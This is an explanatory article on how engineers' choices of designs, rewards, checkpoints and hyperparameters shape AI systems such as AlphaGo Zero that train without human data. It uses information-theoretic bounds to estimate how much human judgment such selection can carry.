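# Human judgment in the selection, tuning and evaluation of AI systems trained without human data

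## How people shape systems that never see human data

Most AI systems learn from things that people have made, such as text, photographs, recorded games, and ratings of one answer against another. A smaller group uses data-free training, which means training on self-play, simulation, formal problems or synthetic data, with no human examples or human feedback in the training signal. A program can play a game against itself millions of times, practise in a simulated world, or work through formal problems that a computer can check. The signal that corrects it then comes from the rules of the game, the simulator or the checker. Human material that enters the training signal, whether as examples to copy, labels, or judgments about which of two outputs is better, counts as direct data.

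People still shape AI systems that are trained without human data. They design the program, run it, evaluate its performance, alter it and run it again, and they decide which versions to keep. A system that has never seen a human example may therefore still bear traces of its builders' judgment. This raises the questions of how much human judgment enters this way, and whether the amount matters to researchers who hope to make advanced AI safer by building it without knowledge of how people think.

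### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the London company DeepMind announced in October 2017. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), experts in computer games had thought grandmaster-level play was still at least ten years away. AlphaGo's engineers first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through self-play.

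AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, present it as an algorithm that learns "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules". Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The network takes in the current board, the seven boards before it and the colour to play. It gives out a probability for each of 362 possible moves (one for every point, plus a pass) and a single number, the value, which estimates who will win. Training goes like this:

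1. The weights start at random, so the first games are nonsense.
2. Before each move the program searches ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations, using the network to decide which lines to explore, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts usually favour much stronger moves than the network would have picked unaided.
3. The program plays the game out against itself, and the rules determine the winner.
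4. An automatic procedure, gradient descent, nudges the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's and its value comes closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produces better games to learn from.

The quantity that gradient descent reduces in step 4 is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it; π is the list of move probabilities from the search and p is the network's own list; θ is the network's weights. The last term discourages large weights. The formula contains no human moves, but people set the constant c to 0.0001 and decided that errors in predicting the winner and the moves should count equally.

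The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, using a network with twice as many blocks, took about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting player beat AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's strongest program until then, by 89 games to 11.

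AlphaGo Master falls just outside the category of systems trained without human data. It used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but human games set its starting weights before self-play began, and it also used hand-crafted features. A reasoning model that practises mathematics or programming by self-play is also outside the category if its network was pretrained on human text. The practice may add no human examples, but the text has already shaped the network. Synthetic data from such a model therefore also derives indirectly from human data.

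### What "without human knowledge" covers

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they supplied, which includes anything an engineer would have to replace before the program could learn a different game of the same general type. The program had the full rules. It scored its training games by the Tromp-Taylor convention, because the usual Chinese, Japanese and Korean scores are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. The network received the position as a 19 by 19 image, to match the board, and the training used the fact that the rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected.

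This seems a fair definition of domain knowledge, but it leaves out every decision that isn't specific to Go, such as basing the network on the best image-recognition designs of the day and choosing the training settings accordingly. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input", a much broader phrase than the paper can support. The paper's narrower claim is that the training algorithm ran without human intervention, which covers only what happened during a run.

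People intervened a lot before and between training runs. In a 2017 Reddit Q&A, Silver said that the team's first attempts at learning entirely from self-play were quite unstable, and that it ran many experiments before finding the algorithm that worked. His colleague Schrittwieser was asked whether the team could have built AlphaGo Zero without the earlier versions. He replied that it had learned a lot from all of them and that those lessons came together in the new program. The earlier versions had trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero did not, but some of what the engineers learned from the earlier versions may well have influenced its design.

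### The inner loop and the outer loop

Developing these systems involves two loops. The inner loop automatically adjusts a network's weights during one training run. In the outer loop, people or programs compare the results of training runs, change the design and train again.

Each turn of the outer loop begins with engineers choosing the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers and connections) and the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings fixed outside the inner loop, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or the amount of exploration in the search. The engineers then start the run. During the inner loop, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. AlphaGo Zero saved one every 1,000 training steps.

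The next step is to compute a validation score, which measures how well a version does on a test that does not directly adjust the weights. For a Go program, the test might be a match against an earlier checkpoint, and for an image classifier, a set of pictures held back from training. A benchmark is a test that many teams share so that they can compare their systems. After scoring, someone looks at the curves, perhaps replays some games, and forms an idea of what went wrong or could be improved. They then make a change, such as a deeper network or a lower learning rate, and start a new run. The outer loop's search space is the set of candidates it can choose from.

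*Open Problems in Applied Deep Learning* (2023) sets out the nested problem in one line:

min over α of M_val(w*(α), α)

α stands for the settings, w*(α) for the weights that a completed run produces under those settings, and M_val for a validation measure on which lower is better. The inner loop finds w*(α), and the outer loop searches for a good α. The bottleneck is that each new α requires a full training run to get one measurement. This also limits human influence, because a team that needs days or weeks per run cannot make many informed choices between runs.

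*Open Problems in Applied Deep Learning* suggests that the first solution that comes to mind for finding α is the intuition of students, researchers and engineers, built up over tens of thousands of collective trials and errors. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) calls this practice "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, in which a laboratory assigns the search to several graduate students, who try things and see what works. HARK stands for hypothesising after the results are known. On this account, in much of deep learning research, researchers find a winning design first and supply the reason later, so even the engineers may be unable to say what they based their choice on.

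A person need not take part in every pass through the outer loop. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), a language model proposes a change to the settings of a training program, the program trains for 300 seconds, and the change is kept only if the validation score improves. The cycle repeats 30 times. Confusingly, the paper calls this whole cycle the inner loop. *NeoResearch* (2026), a system that designs models for time series, also puts the tuning of learning rates and batch sizes in the inner loop and reserves the outer loop for design changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead assigns the weights to the inner loop and the hyperparameters to the outer loop. Only this last usage suits a discussion of human influence, because it separates the automatic adjustment of weights from choices about that adjustment.

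### Where judgment enters

People first choose which designs to consider. This choice is easy to overlook because designs that nobody thought of leave no record. Someone at DeepMind, for example, had to think that a network design from image recognition might suit a Go board. When the search is automated, people still make this choice by setting the limits of the search. *Bilevel Autoresearch* locks two settings to keep the size of the network fixed and lets the language model vary others, including the learning rate and batch size.

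People also choose what the system is rewarded for. AlphaGo Zero's training rewards winning by any margin, a choice that takes a line of code and affects every game the program plays. Go players had complained that AlphaGo made moves no professional would make. Silver answered that such moves are bad only for someone trying to maximise points, as a human player would, and he questioned whether a lower-scoring move is really bad if it leads to a sure win. If the team had rewarded larger wins more, the same system would probably have learned a different style of play.

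People also have to interpret a system's scores. If a program improves for two days and then gets worse, one engineer might suspect a bug, another an unlucky run, and a third a fault in the whole approach. Each would do something different next, and the scores alone do not show who is right. When DeepMind's early self-play experiments proved unstable, the team had to judge whether to repair the method or replace it.

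Finally, people decide when to stop training. A Reddit user asked why AlphaGo Zero's training had ended after 40 days when the program still seemed to be improving. Silver guessed that it was "a question of people and resources and priorities". The strength of the final program thus depended partly on what else DeepMind wanted to do with its staff and machines.

### What a selection can carry

If an engineer compares two learning rates for a Go program and keeps the one that wins more games, the choice reflects knowledge of how to do the task. It depends on facts about Go and gradient descent, and an engineer with quite different tastes would have made the same choice. The decision to reward wins rather than margins of victory reflects a preference about results, since the mathematics of learning doesn't determine which of the two a Go program should pursue. A selection can also contain information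 about human minds, meaning how people reason, what they approve of and what they fail to notice. If a panel of officials reads several systems' proposals for a city's transport and keeps the system whose proposals look best, the choice depends partly on what impresses officials.

A system can learn to do a task without acquiring information about human minds, as AlphaGo Zero shows. Silver and colleagues tested the network from the three-day run on professional games and found that its top-ranked move matched the professional's in 49 per cent of positions, though it had trained on no human games. It also rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study. The likely reason is that people and the program played the same game, and some moves in it are good whoever plays them. Resemblance to human play is therefore weak evidence that a system contains information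 about humans.

A human model is a representation inside an AI system of how people think, what they want or what they approve of. The term comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which argues for more safety research that does without such models. The paper concedes that even tasks that seem independent of humans reveal at least a little about their origins in human motivations, and this surely applies to Go, a game that people invented for their own enjoyment. A preference for winning is also a fact about people, but it is only one fact, and a program could embody it perfectly while representing nothing about how a person weighs evidence or falls for a trick.

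A rough test for human influence is whether the selection would have been the same if nobody's reaction to the system's behaviour had counted. When software tallies wins and keeps the winner, it would have been, because the game results determine the choice. When engineers keep a version because its play struck them as sensible, the selection may have been different without their reaction, and their idea of sensible play has influenced which weights are kept.

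## How many bits a selection can carry

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can give an upper limit on how much of an engineer's judgment a selection can pass into the finished system. It measures information in bits, and one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

### One choice

Suppose a training run produces eight checkpoints and an engineer keeps one. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, because each answer can halve the list. The choice therefore carries at most 3 bits, which is log2 8. In general, a choice among N candidates carries at most log2 N bits. This limit grows slowly, from 6.6 bits for 100 candidates to about 20 bits for a million.

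A choice reaches the ceiling only if every candidate was equally likely to be kept. The general measure is entropy,

H = Σ pᵢ log2(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the engineer keeps candidate i. With two candidates, one of which engineers would keep seven times in eight, the entropy is 0.544 bits, a little over half the maximum. If every engineer would keep the same candidate, it is zero. That is the situation when the rule is to keep whichever program wins most games and the results are already in, so the choice adds nothing of the engineer's own.

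Entropy is an average, so a single outcome can provide more information than that. In the example with two candidates, learning that the engineer kept the unpopular one provides log2 8, or 3 bits. Learning that the engineer kept the popular one provides only 0.19 bits, but that outcome is far more common.

Chance lowers the figure too. Imagine an engineer who likes ten of 100 checkpoints equally well and draws lots among those ten. Before anyone knows the engineer's tastes, all 100 may be equally likely, which makes 6.6 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knew the tastes exactly would still be unsure which of the ten came out of the hat, which leaves 3.3 bits. The difference, also 3.3 bits, is what the choice reveals about the tastes. This difference is the mutual information between two quantities, meaning how many bits knowing one tells about the other. With J for the engineer's judgment and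 C for the choice,

I(J;C) = H(C) − H(C|J)

where H(C|J) is the uncertainty about the choice that remains once J is known. For this to make sense J has to be something that could have been otherwise. One can picture drawing the engineer from a population of engineers with different tastes, and asking how well the choice identifies which of them made it.

### Many choices

The outer loop involves many selections. Two rounds with eight candidates each allow 64 possible records of what the engineer chose, so they carry at most 6 bits. In general, k rounds with N candidates each carry at most k log2 N bits. This limit holds even if the candidates in one round depend on earlier choices, because the engineer still has only N options in each round. If the engineer can also stop early, the simplest way to include that choice is to count "stop here" as one more option in every round.

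Repeated selection is efficient. An engineer who chooses one of 100 candidates in each of three rounds can convey as many bits as one who chooses once among a million, while looking at only 300 candidates.

The same counting applies to what engineers learn from scores. If each of k scores can take m values, there are mᵏ possible sets of scores, so the scores carry at most k log2 m bits about whatever produced them. Fifty scores rounded to whole percentages, from 0 to 100, carry at most 333 bits. If the test has 10,000 items and the software reports the exact number correct, the limit for fifty scores roughly doubles, to about 664 bits. The real figure is usually much lower, because a model trained with a slightly different learning rate from the last one will probably get a similar score.

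### From judgment to weights

These counts apply to the choices, but the question is what ends up in the weights. Let W be the finished weights, and let C now be the record of all the choices. If J can affect W only through C, the three quantities form a chain, J → C → W, and

I(J;W) ≤ I(J;C) ≤ H(C)

The first step is the data-processing inequality. In words, nothing that anyone does to C afterwards, however clever or however random, can increase the information it contains about J. Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, the standard textbook, prove this for any three quantities in such a chain. The bound on human judgment is a derivation from their theorem, and the proof is short enough to repeat in the present notation. There are two ways to split up the information that C and W together give about J:

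I(J;C,W) = I(J;W) + I(J;C|W) = I(J;C) + I(J;W|C)

Once C is known, W gives no further information about J, so the last term is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(J;C|W) is at least zero, and I(J;W) is at most I(J;C). The second step in the bound holds because I(J;C) equals H(C) minus H(C|J), and H(C|J) cannot be negative.

In a textbook exercise, Cover and Thomas describe a chain that starts with many possible states, narrows to k states and then widens again. They ask the reader to show that at most log₂ k bits of information can pass through this bottleneck. An engineer's choice among eight learning rates is a bottleneck of this kind. The training run that follows may play millions of games and adjust millions of weights, but the weights can hold at most 3 bits of information about the engineer's preferences among learning rates. If there was only one candidate, k is 1 and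 the weights can hold no information about those preferences.

This bound depends on two conditions. One is that the candidates came about independently of J, though the simple chain can fail even when they did. Suppose a run produces two checkpoints, one that plays cautiously and one that plays aggressively, and the software labels them A and B at random. An engineer who likes cautious play picks the cautious one. If the record shows only "A", it reveals nothing about the engineer's preference, because someone who liked aggressive play would have picked A just as often. But the finished program plays cautiously, which reveals a full bit. The label alone misses this because J affects the weights through the choice and the candidates together.

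The repair is to include the menu, M, which is the full set of candidates on offer. Anyone who holds both the menu and the choice can recover the finished weights, so

I(J;W) ≤ I(J;M,C) = I(J;M) + I(J;C|M)

If the menu is independent of the engineer's judgment, I(J;M) is zero, and the remaining information is at most H(C|M), the uncertainty about the choice for someone who can see the candidates. That is at most log2 N, so the original limit still holds. Over k rounds the limit is k log2 N, provided that a program generates each new menu from the earlier menus and choices alone. Another exercise in Cover and Thomas has the same structure, with a hidden object instead of the engineer's taste and random questions instead of menus. It also shows that two independent questions give at most twice as much information as one. Two rounds of selection can give less than twice as much, because an engineer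 with a single strong preference will mostly express it again in the second round.

The independence condition is often false. AlphaGo Zero's engineers wrote the designs they compared, so the options already reflected their judgment before they chose among them. The bound works best for a choice among checkpoints that one run saved automatically. For a design that a person wrote, a better measure is the length of the description needed to reproduce it, as in a method called Rip van Winkle's Razor.

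The other condition is that the environment, meaning the rules of the game, the simulator and the reward, stays the same whatever the engineer thinks of the results. If an engineer dislikes how a simulated robot walks and rewrites the simulator's friction model, that judgment affects the weights but isn't covered by the record of choices. One can add the rewrite to C, but then the count has to include every rewrite the engineer might have made, which nobody has listed.

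### The best of n draws

A common form of automatic selection is best-of-n, in which a program draws n outputs from a model, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers use it mainly with language models, but the arithmetic is the same when someone trains n copies of a Go program from different random starting weights and keeps the strongest.

The usual measure of what this does is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs before and after selection. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after selection and its probability before, then average over the outputs that selection delivers. For best-of-n the divergence is at most

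log n − (n − 1)/n

This uses natural logarithms, so the answer is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For n = 100 it is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits, whereas specifying the winner's position in the list takes log2 100, or 6.6 bits.

The 6.6 bits identify which of the 100 draws won, while the 5.2 bits measure how unusual the winner is compared with everything the model could have produced. If selection always delivered something from the top hundredth of that range, every output there would become 100 times as likely, and the divergence would be exactly log 100. But all 100 draws fall below the top hundredth with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Averaging over all the places where the winner might land makes the divergence smaller than log n by (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 1.4 bits when n is 100.

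The smaller number also gives a tighter bound on what an observer can learn about human judgment from the winner alone. Suppose J decides how to rank the draws, and the draws are independent of J. The mutual information between J and the winner can't exceed the average divergence, so the observer learns at most 5.2 bits about what the selector valued. Someone who also has the 99 rejects can compare them with the winner and may learn up to 6.6 bits.

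For several years researchers treated the formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, and showed with a toy example how loose it can be. A model produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the selector prefers 1. After best-of-n, the chance of getting a 0 is 1 in 2ⁿ. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, because selection can at most raise the probability of a 1 from one half to certainty.

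Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived the same bound using the data-processing inequality and worked out that it is exact, roughly, when the possible outputs form a continuum and scores never tie. The formula is also close when the model is very unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws. Neural networks trained from different random starting weights should meet this condition, so 5.2 bits is probably about right for choosing among them.

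Mroueh also bounds the average gain in score from selection. If the scores of ordinary outputs have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ times the square root of twice the divergence in nats. The limit is therefore 2.7σ for the best of 100 outputs and 4.1σ for the best of 10,000, so generating a hundred times as many outputs raises it by about half.

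### Flattering scores

Selection by score has a side effect that researchers also measure in nats, and it is easy to confuse with the passage of human judgment. If a team tests 100 equally good models and reports the best score, the report will be too high, because the winner probably had some luck with the test items. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the size of this error for any method of selection. Let φ be the list of scores that the models got and T the model that the team picks. If each score is an average over n independent test items, the expected gap between the winner's reported score and its true one is at most

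σ √(2I/n)

Here I is the mutual information between T and φ, in nats, and σ describes how widely the result on a single item can vary. When each item is either right or wrong, σ is at most 0.5.

For 100 models and 10,000 test items, I is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, and the bound is ½√(2 × 4.6 / 10,000) ≈ 0.015. So picking the best of 100 models inflates the reported accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. With a million models, the limit rises to 2.6 points. With 100 models but only 100 test items, it is 15 points, enough to make the comparison nearly worthless.

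The I in this formula measures how much the choice depends on noise in the data, meaning whatever would change if the team collected a fresh set of test items. It does not measure human preference. Suppose an engineer ignores the scores and keeps the model whose style of play they like best. If style is unrelated to luck on the test, I is zero and the model's score is unbiased, although the choice may have carried up to 6.6 bits of the engineer's taste. If software instead keeps the model with the highest score, no human preference enters at that step, but I can be as high as 4.6 nats.

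I also shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. Russo and Zou simulated a choice among 1,000 estimates, one of which had a higher true mean than the others. As they raised that mean, that estimate was selected more often, and both the mutual information and the bias fell. Choosing partly at random also reduces I. If the team picks at random among the ten highest-scoring of 100 equally good models, I drops from log 100 to log 10, and the limit in the example drops from 1.5 points to 1.1.

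### Using the same test again and again

So far the team has picked once from a list. In practice it looks at the scores, changes the design and reuses the same test, which can produce much larger errors. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) surveys the research on this problem, which began with Dwork and colleagues and with Hardt and Ullman. If an analyst fixes all k questions about a data set of n items in advance, the largest error in the answers grows in proportion to √(log k / n). If each question may depend on the earlier answers, the error can grow at least as fast as √(k/n).

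In Smith's example, each item has a label and a row of features, all set by coin tosses, so no rule can predict the label more than half the time. An analyst measures how well each of k − 1 features predicts the label, builds a classifier that takes a majority vote among the features that scored above 50 per cent, and tests it on the same data. The classifier appears to be right 55 per cent of the time when k is a tenth of n, and 67 per cent when k equals n.

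This is so much worse than picking the best single feature because the selection can carry far more bits. Picking one feature is a choice among k − 1, which carries about log2 k bits. The analyst instead decides separately whether to keep or drop each of k − 1 features, so the result is one of 2ᵏ⁻¹ possible classifiers and takes up to k − 1 bits to identify. When k is a tenth of n, Russo and Zou's formula limits the inflation to 19 percentage points. The actual inflation is 5 points, well below that limit.

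The precision of the answers matters too. Smith points out that someone could design a question whose answer encodes the entire data set in its last digits, after which the answer to a second question could be wrong by almost any amount. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but it shows why m belongs in k log2 m. Rounding the scores lowers the ceiling, and adding a little random noise to each answer gives a better guarantee. With the right amount of noise, the error scales as k^(1/4)/√n, even when every question depends on the earlier answers. Another option is to split the data into k parts and use each part once, but each answer then rests on only n/k items.

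An engineer who keeps returning to the same test therefore passes information from it into the design. This information mostly reflects chance if a computer generated the test items, but some of it may be about people if they wrote the items.

### Amount and effect

The number of bits in a selection measures how much information it carries, but is a poor guide to how much it affects the system. If AlphaGo Zero's training had given +1 for a loss and −1 for a win, instead of the reverse, the same algorithm would have trained for the same 40 days and learned to lose. The choice between the two reward schemes carries one bit. A team's choice among versions that differ only in how they play once the game is already won could carry thousands of bits.

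Best-of-n sampling is a less dramatic example of the same thing. Beirami and colleagues proved that the best of n draws beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and exactly that often when ties are impossible. For n = 100 the limit is 99 per cent. About five bits are therefore enough to produce something the selector prefers to a fresh draw almost every time, so a low bit count doesn't show that the selection was harmless.

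Selection also can't produce a trait that no candidate has. The chance that at least one of n draws has some trait is at most n times the chance that a single draw has it. If one candidate in a million has the trait, the winner among 100 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of having it, however much the selector wants it. A panel of officials choosing among Go programs might get one whose style they enjoy, but they won't get one that understands officials unless one of the candidates already does. Even then, the understanding would have come from whatever produced that candidate, since the panel's choice supplied only the few bits needed to identify it.

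Repeated rounds of selection loosen this limit when each round's candidates are derived from the last winner. Animal breeders work this way, and over many generations they get animals that no single litter would have contained. The limit then applies to each round separately, and what the whole process can reach depends on the variation that the candidates supply in each round. The breeder's taste can still contribute at most k log2 N bits over k rounds of N candidates each.

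## Choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters by score

Software makes many of the selections in a project like AlphaGo Zero. It compares checkpoints or tries settings and keeps whichever scores best, often hundreds of times. A long series of choices can carry a lot of information, but how much of it reflects human judgment depends on what decides each choice.

### AlphaGo Zero's checkpoint test

AlphaGo Zero's software saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, and each new network played 400 games against the best network so far. Both sides always played the move their search had tried most often. If the new network won more than 55 per cent of the games, it became the best network and generated the next self-play games, in batches of 25,000. Otherwise the old network kept generating them. The test decided only which network generated the training data, because gradient descent continued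 from the latest weights whether or not they had passed.

Silver and colleagues set the margin at 55 per cent "to avoid selecting on noise alone". When two players are equally strong, the standard deviation of the win rate over 400 games is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. The threshold is therefore two standard deviations above an even score, and an equal player passes about 2 per cent of the time, assuming that the games are independent. The same calculation for other strengths gives:

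| True win rate of the new network | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

The test is strict enough that most small improvements fail it. Rejecting them probably did little harm, because the network kept training and a later checkpoint could pass once the improvements had added up. Promoting a checkpoint that passed by luck also does little harm, because a player no better than the old one generates games that are about as good.

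The three-day run took 700,000 training steps, which makes 700 yes-or-no decisions and at most 700 bits. The 40-day run took 3.1 million steps, so its maximum is 3,100 bits. The actual amount is lower if most checkpoints failed. If one in ten passed, for example, each decision would carry 0.47 bits, and all 700 would carry about 330 bits.

Hardly any of this is human judgment. Once the engineers had fixed the test, every result depended only on the strength of the two networks, the rules of Go and luck. An engineer who preferred elegant play could not express that preference in any of the 700 decisions. The engineers did choose to play 400 games per test, set the threshold at 55 per cent, run a comparison every 1,000 steps and use the current best network as the opponent. If they were choosing among the whole percentages from 50 to 60, their choice of threshold carried at most 3.5 bits. The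 data-processing inequality implies that the later decisions can't contain more information about the engineers than the design of the test did.

DeepMind soon dropped the test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero keeps a single network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest weights, which eliminates the 700 decisions and the human choice of a threshold. In Go it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The match shows that a program can reach this level without the test, but not that removing the test helped, since AlphaZero differed in other ways too.

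### Bayesian optimisation in AlphaGo

A checkpoint test compares networks. To choose hyperparameters, DeepMind used Bayesian optimisation, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*. The original AlphaGo had learned from human games, but the score that guided its tuning came entirely from games between versions of the program.

The team first tried a simpler method, which was to vary one setting at a time and play 1,000 games for each value. With 400 graphics processors, each value took about 6.7 hours. Six settings with five values each would have taken more than eight days, and the team was changing the program all the time. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer games because it uses a statistical model to decide what to try next:

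1. The engineers fix a baseline player with known settings. They also decide which hyperparameters to tune, between 3 and 10 at a time.
2. The software fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that gives a predicted win rate for every possible combination of settings and an estimate of how uncertain the prediction is. It is most certain close to combinations that the software has already tried.
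3. The software proposes the combination with the highest expected improvement.
4. A player with those settings plays 50 games against the baseline, and the result goes back into the model.
5. After a few hundred rounds, the software recommends the combination with the highest predicted win rate.

The expected improvement in step 3 is

EI(θ) = E[max{f(θ) − f*, 0}]

Here θ is a combination of settings, f(θ) is its unknown win rate and f* is a target, usually the best result so far. The average is over every win rate possible under the model, and a result below the target counts as zero improvement. If the target is 55 per cent, a combination with a predicted win rate of 52 per cent, give or take 1 point, has almost no expected improvement. One with a predicted win rate of 50 per cent, give or take 8 points, has an expected improvement of about 1.3 points, so the software would try it first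 even though its predicted win rate is lower.

When two players are evenly matched, the win rate over fifty games has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If 300 combinations were all as good as the baseline, the luckiest would probably win about 70 per cent of its games. Step 5 therefore uses the model's prediction, which also takes account of results for similar settings, rather than the best observed score.

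An evaluation of fifty games without draws has 51 possible results, from no wins to 50, so it provides at most log2 51, or 5.7, bits of information. Three hundred evaluations provide at most about 1,700 bits. A lot of this is luck, since the number of wins for a player equal to the baseline has an entropy of about 3.9 bits from chance alone. The final recommendation is also much smaller, since ten settings, each specified to one part in a hundred, take 66 bits. Most of those bits concern Go, the search algorithm and the hardware. For instance, the best values changed when DeepMind moved AlphaGo to new processors.

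In two design iterations before the match with Lee Sedol, the tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate against the untuned version from 50 per cent to 63.2 and 64.4 per cent, equivalent to gains of 94 and 103 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. Chen and colleagues do not state how many games these percentages are based on. The gains were larger for the fast versions of AlphaGo that generated training data, at 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo points for four key versions. Tuning these fast versions affected the weights of later networks as well as the way the finished program searched.

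The team also tuned a formula for dividing thinking time among moves. The resulting player won 66.5 per cent of its games against one that spent 30 seconds on every move. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the effect of tuning AlphaGo before the match, but the body attributes it to time control alone.

### Hand-tuned and machine-tuned values

The software found values "very different" from the ones engineers had chosen by hand. Many settings interacted, so changing one helped only if others changed too, and in some cases the engineers couldn't have found the best values even by tuning two at a time. Automatic tuning therefore removed some human judgment from the program by replacing the engineers' guesses with values that won games.

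People still decided what the numbers meant. AlphaGo judged a position in two ways, with its value network and with rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. At first it combined the two in a fixed ratio. The engineers then wrote a formula in which the ratio r could change during a game:

r(m, n) = σ(σ⁻¹(r₀) + am + b log n)

Here m is the move number, n is how often the search has visited the position, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Software searched for the best r₀, a and b. r₀ and a depended heavily on each other, so earlier attempts to tune them by hand had failed. When the engineers plotted the good combinations, they noticed that nearly all of them gave about the same ratio around move 150. They rewrote the formula around that move, which made it easier to tune. The best value of b was zero, so the number of visits didn't matter.

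Over successive versions, the tuning put more and more weight on the value network, and the team eventually abandoned rollouts, including in AlphaGo Zero. The tuning results influenced AlphaGo Zero's design because engineers read them and decided to remove rollouts. Counting only the software's choices would leave out this decision.

### From one program to the next

AlphaGo Zero's engineers tuned its search settings with a Gaussian process to maximise the self-play strength of a network from a preliminary run. Before the 40-day run, they retuned the settings using the network from the three-day run. The 40-day run reused no weights from the earlier networks, but its few tuned search settings carried some information about how those networks played.

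AlphaZero then used the same hyperparameters for chess, shogi and Go, without tuning them for each game. The "sole exception" given in the paper was the random noise that the program mixes into its move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. The engineers set the noise parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves in a typical position. A lower value concentrates the noise on fewer moves. The methods section mentions another number that depended on the game, a maximum length after which the software declared a chess or shogi game drawn. The engineers could set both numbers without searching for the values that won the most games.

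Silver and colleagues report in the AlphaZero paper that the chess program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and that the shogi program lost 8 of 100 against Elmo, a champion shogi program. Most of the settings therefore can't have been very specific to Go, although tuning them for chess might have made the chess program even stronger. Reusing the settings also meant that nobody chose new ones for chess, so this step added no new bits. This is why using one fixed configuration for many tasks can safeguard against human influence, but any judgment already in the settings carries over.

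### Selecting throughout training

Bayesian optimisation usually changes the hyperparameters only after a result is available. Population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, makes the same kind of selection while the networks are still learning. A group of networks, between 10 and 80 in the experiments with games, trains in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters. Every few million actions, the software compares each network's recent scores with those of the others. In one version of the method, it replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a network in the bottom 20 per cent with those of a random network from the top 20 per cent. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and training continues.

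The method changes the settings on a schedule during the run, which often works better than any fixed value. On some tasks it gradually lowered the learning rate, as engineers often do by hand. Jaderberg and colleagues compared it with random search, in which the same number of networks train with random settings and never copy each other. On 15 levels of a three-dimensional maze environment, the average score rose from 93 per cent of human performance with random search to 106 per cent with the method. It rose from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games, and from 36 to 39 per cent on six small tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II. The selection used the rewards from the games, and human performance was only the unit for reporting the results.

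No one uses their own taste to decide which networks are copied. Scores determine which networks count as strong or weak. In a population of 40, a random number generator then picks which of the eight strong networks a weak one copies, a choice of 3 bits. A run may involve thousands of these choices, but it contains no more of the engineers' judgment than they put into the score, the starting range of the settings and the copying rules.

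Those rules can matter a lot, because the method always favours networks that are doing well now and can eliminate one that would have done better later. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* reports worse and more variable results with populations of 10 or fewer. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-tuned learning-rate schedules often keep the rate high for much of the training before lowering it, whereas greedy selection can lead to low performance later in training. People therefore have to decide how long the method should wait before comparing networks, which affects how strongly it favours short-term gains. The method also suits self-play, and *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) applied it to AlphaZero.

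### How much the settings matter

Studies of reinforcement learning, which covers methods that learn from rewards, including self-play, mostly suggest that the choice of settings is important. AlphaZero is a possible counterexample, because its settings worked well in three different games.

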